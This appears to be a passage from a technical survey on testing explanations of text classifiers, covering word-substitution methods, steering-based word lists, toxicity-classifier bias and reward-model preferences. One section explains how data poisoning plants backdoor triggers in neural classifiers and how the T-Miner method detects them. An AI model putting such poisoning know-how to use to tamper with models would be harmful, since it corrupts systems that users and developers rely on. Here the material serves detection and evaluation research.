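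One example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". OLM assigned "forced" a lot of relevance, while deletion and the other methods tested assigned it little. Among 100 substitutes for "forced", BERT produced "familiar" nine times, and the classifier still classified the review as negative with full confidence. BERT also produced "warm" four times and "beautiful" twice, and either word lowered the negative probability to below 0.001. This may be because "forced" is important, or because "warm" and "beautiful" are so strong that they would flip the label in almost any position. OLM's score combines the effect of the original word with the effects of its substitutes.

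Harbecke and Alt do not claim to have shown that OLM is more accurate. They say that no general way of evaluating explanations exists, and a low correlation with deletion shows only that the two methods differ. They also concede that a language model may produce grammatical sentences that make no sense for the task.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested whether realistic substitutes help. They studied input marginalisation, a method Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is closely related to OLM but compares log-odds instead of probabilities. Pham and colleagues ran it with BERT-based classifiers on film reviews, sentence pairs and reading comprehension questions. Across six measures, they found no evidence that it was better than deleting the word.

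The tests used to compare the methods were a problem, because each method did better on the test that altered texts in the same way as the method did. A common test deletes the highest-ranked words one by one and records how far the class probability falls. On film reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.424 when words were ranked by deletion and 0.473 when they were ranked by input marginalisation, where lower is better. When the test replaced words using BERT instead of deleting them, the order reversed, with 0.507 for deletion and 0.492 for input marginalisation. Kim and colleagues had used only the BERT replacement test, and they had not included plain deletion among the methods they compared.

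Pham and colleagues therefore also retrained the classifier on film reviews without their highest-ranked words. If the ranking is good, this should remove the useful words and lower the new classifier's accuracy. Removing 10% of the words at random lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.2%. Removing the top 10% lowered it to 74.6% when words were ranked by deletion and to 76.2% when they were ranked by input marginalisation. With 20% or 30% removed, the two methods did not differ significantly.

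The first of two proposed explanations for the lack of improvement is that deleting one word seldom does much harm. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by one to five percentage points, so realistic substitutes had little lost accuracy to restore.

The second applies to any method of this type. If the language model gives the original word a probability π, then that share of the substitutes is the original word again, and the formula for OLM's score simplifies to

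r(xᵢ) = (1 − π) · [D(c|x) − average class probability with the other substitutes]

A word's score cannot exceed 1 − π, where π is the probability BERT gives that word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so "hot" scores near zero even if the classifier relies on it completely. High probabilities were common. BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the average probability of these correct predictions was at least 0.81. A word with a probability of 0.81 can score at most 0.19.

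Pham and colleagues also replaced the last layer of the film-review classifiers with random numbers, which should make the old scores meaningless. The scores of 71% of words changed sign with deletion, but only 62% did with input marginalisation, because part of each input marginalisation score depends on BERT and not on the classifier.

An investigator could remove this limit by dividing the score by 1 − π, which excludes the original word from the substitutes. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining substitutes for a highly predictable word are very improbable, so the altered text is still unrealistic. To learn anything about "hot" in "prepare hot air balloons", the investigator has to accept a strange phrase, either "prepare cold air balloons" or "prepare air balloons".

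Realistic substitutes were more useful when many words changed at once. LIME's altered copies lack about half their words on average, and the classifiers were 16 to 26 percentage points less accurate on them than on the originals. Pham and colleagues let BERT fill the gaps and repeated the retraining test on film reviews. When the top 30% of words were removed, accuracy was 70.8% with the filled-in version and 77.5% with ordinary LIME. This suggests testing a single word by deleting or swapping it, and using a language model to fill the gaps when an edit removes many words.

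### How the choice of language model changes the answer

A word's frequency ratio depends on the language model as well as the classifier. In the example, 40% of the texts with "friends" contain "great", and "friends" has a ratio of 1.5. If another language model wrote "great" in 10% of all texts and in 10% of those with "friends", the ratio would be 1. If a third mentioned friends mostly in stories about quarrels, and only 2% of its texts with "friends" contained "great", the ratio would be 0.87. "Friends" would look positive, neutral or slightly negative, although the classifier ignores the word in all three cases.

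The choice of language model also affects the ratios of true decision words. The classifier gives every text with "great" a class probability of 0.9, but the ratio divides this by the average class probability of all texts. If the language model writes "great" in 1% of its texts, the ratio is 2.9. If it writes "great" in half of them, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for "friends" under the first model. Frequency ratios from different language models therefore can't be compared directly.

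The regression is less sensitive to the choice of language model. With exact sampling and a linear classifier, the weights are the same for every language model that produces the words often enough to estimate them. With a neural classifier, the weights differ, because the average effect of "good" depends on how often the language model writes "not good". Some of this difference is real, since a word can have a large effect in forum posts and a small one in product reviews. A single number for each word therefore has to refer to one kind of text. Chaffin and Delaunay used only OPT-125m, so their results don't show how much the word lists would change with another model.

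*Double Trouble* offers some evidence on single-word replacement. Pham and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons on film reviews with RoBERTa in place of BERT, and the two tests favoured the same methods. They also trained BERT further on film reviews, which made it somewhat better at guessing missing words in them. Using this version to fill the gaps LIME leaves improved the retraining results in some settings but not others, and it slightly reduced agreement with the words that people had marked as important. These results are averages over a whole dataset, so they could stay the same even if individual words moved up or down the list.

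Therapy probably depends more on its language model than single-word replacement methods do, because the model writes the whole text rather than one word of a real text. It therefore determines which words occur together as well as which words occur at all.

An investigator can use this dependence as a check by generating texts with two language models, or with one model and two kinds of prompt, such as the openings of a product review and a forum post. If "friends" drops off the list when the texts read like reviews, it probably only occurred alongside a word that influences the classifier, or its own effect depends on context. If it stays, the result is harder to interpret, because the same words may occur together in both sets of texts. Language models learn from much of the same web text, and people who write about their friends may use "great" more often in reviews too.

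## Whether the method works on neural classifiers with known decision words

Chaffin and Delaunay tested Therapy only on logistic regressions, whose decision words can be read from their weights. To check an explanation of a neural classifier, researchers need another way to know its decision words. Du and colleagues ran Label Forensics on neural classifiers but had no list of true decision words to compare with the results. The most reliable way to get such a list is to plant the words during training, as people who attack classifiers do.

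### Recovering hidden trigger words

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a classifier by tampering with its training data. The attacker inserts a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, into some of the training texts and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. The trained classifier behaves normally except on texts that contain the trigger. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a scathing film review that a classifier considers negative with 91% confidence. Adding the word "screenplay" makes the classifier consider it positive with 95% confidence.

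Their method, T-Miner, looks for triggers without using any real texts:

1. A program builds strings of 15 random words from the classifier's vocabulary, and the classifier labels 5,000 of them.
2. A neural network, the generator, learns to rewrite strings from one class so that the classifier assigns them to another. The training objective favours rewrites that keep most of the string, reach the target class and add the same words to many different strings.
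3. The generator rewrites 1,000 new strings. The words it adds are the candidates, together with variants that swap in its next-best choices.
4. The program inserts each candidate into 200 random strings and keeps it only if at least 60% of them change class.
5. The program compares the classifier's internal response to each remaining candidate with its response to random phrases. If a candidate stands out, the program reports a backdoor.

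Azizi and colleagues trained 240 classifiers with backdoors and 240 without, all of them neural networks. The tasks were restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, fake news and AG News, the dataset that Chaffin and Delaunay also used. T-Miner flagged all 240 classifiers with backdoors and wrongly flagged three of the others. It was less successful at recovering the whole trigger:

| Words in the trigger | Classifiers | Recovered at least one word | Recovered every word |
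|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first row is the best available evidence that a generator guided by a neural classifier can find a decision word it was not given. Longer triggers may be recovered only in part. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner recovered only "stuffed", as part of the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful". That phrase changed the class of 98% of the random strings, but "wonderful" probably contributed to this, since the target class was positive reviews.

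T-Miner's three false alarms all came from restaurant-review classifiers, where it had found phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal". Although these phrases were not backdoors, they count as successes in a search for decision words, because "delicious" occurred in 20% of the positive training reviews and inserting the phrases changed the classifier's output.

In step 4, T-Miner tests the influence of each candidate from the generator by inserting it into strings, and this removed many candidates. In an earlier version of the search on AG News, the generator produced "nba", "nascar" and "stadium" for turning world news into sports news, but these words changed the class of too few strings to pass. They may well have some influence, just not enough to outweigh the rest of a string. Therapy has no such test, so its top words are more like T-Miner's candidates before filtering.

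T-Miner also generates text differently from Therapy. It needs access to the classifier's internals because its generator learns from gradients passed through the classifier. Its starting strings contain rare words as often as common ones, whereas Therapy depends on a language model that may rarely write "screenplay". A class score alone was not enough for T-Miner. When Azizi and colleagues removed the part of the objective that favours adding the same words to every string, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoors. In seven of those, the trigger words never appeared among the candidates.

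Common words were the hardest to find. In a separate test, Azizi and colleagues built triggers of two to four words from the most frequent 5% of the vocabulary. T-Miner flagged 125 of 150 classifiers, but it recovered none of the trigger words in 63 of these and flagged them because of other phrases. It therefore found a trigger word in only 62 of the 150, or 41%. The researchers explain that a frequent word also occurs in many untampered texts of both classes, which weakens the classifier's association between the word and the target class.

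Planted triggers are also unusually strong, because the researchers increased the number of tampered texts until the trigger worked nearly every time. Most words that an ordinary classifier has learned to use have a much smaller effect on its decision, which also depends on hundreds of other words.

### Language models steered away from toxicity

Toxicity classifiers give high scores to insulting or hateful text. Researchers have often used them to make language models less offensive by steering the models toward low-scoring text. According to earlier studies, these classifiers also tend to give high scores to harmless text that mentions minority groups or is written in African-American English. If steered text reflects the classifier, using the classifier to steer a language model away from toxicity should also make this harmless text rarer.

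*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GPT-2 and four methods, including PPLM and GeDi. The study measured how well each altered model predicted a fixed set of harmless tweets, rather than counting words in generated text. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

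They also used pairs of tweets with the same content in the two dialects. Unaltered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's steering strength. Crowdworkers compared continuations of such tweets and found that steering reduced quality more on African-American English prompts, especially in staying on topic.

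The direction of these results fits the known bias, but their size says little about the classifier. If a model sampled exactly from the class-conditional distribution, the perplexity of a text of n tokens would change by a factor of

[Z / D(c|x)]^(1/n)

For a tweet of 20 tokens, a factor of 4.3 would require D(c|x) to be about 2 × 10⁻¹³ times the average class probability. A classifier is very unlikely to give harmless tweets so low a probability of being harmless, so most of the increase must come from the way PPLM alters the language model at every token. Xu and colleagues also note that they trained their classifier on online comments, not tweets, which probably accounts for part of the damage.

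A small change in perplexity can also hide a large bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) proves that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of texts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens in a text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. With ε = 0.1 and n = 50, the limit is 0.046, an increase in perplexity of less than 5%. A filter could stay within this limit while rejecting every text about actresses, which would remove the word "actress" from the output. Word counts would reveal this bias much more clearly than perplexity does.

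Welbl and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages, keeping only the 22% that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored at 0.05 or lower. They then had the model continue a set of prompts and scored its output with the same classifier. In the one word count they reported, 30.2% of the continuations that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

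This resembles the unsteered baseline for Therapy. Counting turned up a word that earlier research had already linked to false alarms, and human raters confirmed that there were many false alarms. After strong filtering, they judged most continuations with very high scores to be harmless.

The classifier was therefore often wrong about these texts, but that doesn't show that "gay" was the reason. The word may have come up because of the prompts, and its frequency in low-scoring continuations matters as much as in high-scoring ones. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in the same continuations and scoring them again would directly measure the word's influence on the scores.

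For dialect, the researchers compared the classifier with human readers. They prompted the filtered model with tweets and had it write 25 continuations of each. The chance that the classifier scored at least one as toxic was 0.22 for African-American English tweets and 0.14 for White-Aligned ones. Human raters found hardly any toxicity in the continuations of either group, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large. The classifier seems to have reacted to something about the dialect that readers didn't find toxic, though the two measures are not quite the same. A dialect involves many words, spellings and constructions, so this result doesn't identify any decision word.

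Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies of toxicity data to attribute their results to biased training labels. This is plausible, but they did not edit texts to see which words changed their own classifier's scores. The toxicity studies are consistent with the idea that steered text reveals what a classifier uses. They do not confirm it, because no one first predicted decision words from the steered text and then tested them on the classifier.

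### Preference training as a form of steering

Companies that build chatbots usually train them on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r(x). The company then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original distribution p(x). The new distribution q should maximise

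J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · Σ q(x) · log[q(x) / p(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x′) · exp(r(x′)/β)

Substituting r(x) = β · log[q\*(x)/p(x)] + β · log Z into the objective gives

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence KL(q ‖ q\*) is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the optimum. It has the same form as the class-conditional distribution and equals it when r(x) = log D(c|x) and β = 1. A smaller β strengthens the preference for high-scoring texts. If a word adds 0.1 to the score of any text that contains it, those texts become 1.1 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and 2.7 times as likely when β = 0.1.

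Real training only approximates this optimum, but the words a chatbot uses unusually often should still hint at what its reward model scored highly, or what the people behind it preferred.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such words by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after it. Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Both versions completed 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, of which they had seen the first half. These were some of the largest changes, in uses per million words:

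| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The comparison recovered 28 of 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of chatbots. But it also produced "radar", because of a difference in topic rather than a preference for the word. Several of the original abstracts were about radar, and the trained version kept to their subject better than the untrained one. Thank-you messages may have put "ve" on Therapy's list in a similar way. The ratios for the rarest words are also imprecise, since 0.6 uses per million is one or two occurrences in the whole sample.

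The trained version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so preference training isn't the only possible cause. To test whether preference training could be a cause, Juzek and Ward asked people which texts they preferred. They generated many versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many overused words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger percentage increases. They then chose 30 pairs in which one version had a high score and the other a low one. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more overused words.

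If these ratings are treated as independent, they differ significantly from 50%. But they are not independent, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward report a highly significant result from a second analysis that accounts for this, but the reported test compares the average of 0.524 with zero instead of 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

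The most overused word, "nuanced", did not fit the pattern either. When the high-scoring version contained it, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that version, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have come to dislike the word because they associate it with chatbots. They noticed this only after collecting the data and say it needs further study. If the people who rated answers for Meta felt the same way, "nuanced" became more frequent for some reason other than a preference for the word.

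The two versions in a pair also differed in many words, so the experiment can show that people prefer a certain style, but not that any one word caused the preference. To show that, the researchers would need pairs that differ in a single word.

Some overused patterns are sentence structures rather than particular words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is about chatbots' habit of denying one thing in order to assert another, as in "not a setback but an opportunity". The paper names preference training as the probable main cause, but says this is an inference, since it compares chatbots only with human writers, not with language models from before preference training. Therapy's word list could at best contain "not" and "but" for this pattern, and a reader would be unlikely to guess the pattern from those two words.

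### Scoring every token directly

Anyone with access to a reward model can test its preferences directly instead of inferring them from a chatbot's writing. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. That was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma.

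This measures influence rather than association, because the question stays fixed and only the answer changes. One of the Gemma-based models gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Its lowest-scoring words included "killers" at −9.31, and "blacks" and "pathologist", both at −9.25. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to groups such as gay people, Black people and Jews. They suspect this is a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content. The toxicity studies found the same kind of bias, but here the researchers could observe a word's effect on the score without steering.

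Before scoring tokens this way, they had looked at the next-token probabilities of fine-tuned language models. These favoured common words like "The" and "A", although the researchers think a different prompt might have worked better. This can happen because a token's probability under q\* depends on p(x) as well as on the reward. Juzek and Ward's comparison of two versions corrects for this, as does Therapy's comparison of classes.

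Direct scoring rates each token as a one-word answer, and that score may differ from the token's effect in the middle of a review. The rankings also changed with the wording of the question. They varied considerably between reward models trained for similar purposes, so a list from one model can't be used to check the words found for another.

Measuring each word's effect directly takes few enough classifier runs that an investigator could make a reference list of decision words to check Therapy against for almost any classifier. They could insert each of 50,000 words into each of 100 reviews and average the change in class probability for each word. That takes 5 million runs, about a third of what Therapy needs to write texts for a single class. If measuring every word takes fewer runs than Therapy's search, the search is useful mainly for finding texts in which unexpected words matter.

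### A direct test

No study described here planted a word in a neural classifier, used that classifier to steer an ordinary language model, and then checked whether the word ranked first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) provides most of what such a test would need, although they designed their own test for methods that score the words of a single text, such as LIME.

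The researchers begin with a real dataset and add 20% more examples by copying texts, inserting special tokens and setting the label by a rule. Under the simplest rule, the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. Under the second, these tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present. Under the last, both tokens are present and the one that comes first determines the class. For the two harder rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token doesn't indicate the class.

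Next, they check that the classifier has learned the rule. A classifier trained on the mixed data must label nearly every test text with a planted rule correctly, while one trained on the original data must do no better than chance. Their neural classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on these texts, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. They measure how many of an explanation's top words are planted only after this check.

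These are some of the results for short film-review texts, where a score of 1.00 is perfect. The two gradient methods use the classifier's internals. LSTM is an older type of neural network than BERT.

| Method | Classifier | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
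| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A method that was perfect on one type of network could fail on the other, so good results on logistic regression would not guarantee good results on BERT. LIME varied less between the two networks, perhaps because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Therapy also uses only the outputs, so the type of network may matter less for it than the kind of rule the network has learned.

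Therapy in its current form would fail on the last rule. Texts of both classes contain "#0" and "#1" equally often and differ only in the order of these two tokens, so a regression on single words could not distinguish the classes. Under the second rule, Therapy could find "#0" and "#1" but not the third token, which is equally common in both classes.

To apply the protocol to steered text, an investigator would have to plant a real word instead of an invented token like "#1", which a language model would never write. Bastings and colleagues allow this if no text in the training data contradicts the rule. The investigator could make "lantern" a sign of a positive review, for instance, after removing any negative reviews that contain the word. They would also need to check that "lantern" changes the classifier's output in text written by the language model, since OPT-125m's forum chat looks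 very different from the reviews.

Therapy would then steer OPT-125m with this classifier and with an otherwise identical one trained without the planted rule. If "lantern" ranks near the top of the first classifier's word list and far down the second's, the difference must be due to the classifier. "Great" and "love" would probably be on both lists, which is fine because both classifiers probably use them as decision words.

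The planted words should range from common to rare, because the search may never try the rare ones. With Therapy's exploration constant of 5 and 50 simulations, an untried token with probability p gets a PUCT value of at most 5 × p × √50, or about 35p, if its average score starts at zero. If the tokens already tried have an average score of 0.5, p must exceed about 1.4% for the search to try the new one. "Lantern" might reach that probability after "she lit the", but hardly ever in a comment about a phone. This threshold doesn't apply to text sampled without steering.

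The rules should also vary in strength. A word that determines the label every time is easier to find than most real decision words, so some planted words should agree with the label only 60% or 70% of the time.

The test also needs words that accompany a planted word without influencing the classifier. If OPT-125m often writes "candle" near "lantern", the investigator can replace "candle" in a sample of texts to confirm that the classifier ignores it, then check where Therapy ranks it. If "candle" ranks high along with "lantern", Therapy's ranking reflects association as well as influence. Running unsteered sampling and SHAP on the same classifiers, with the same number of classifier runs for each method, would show whether steering finds planted words that the other two methods miss.
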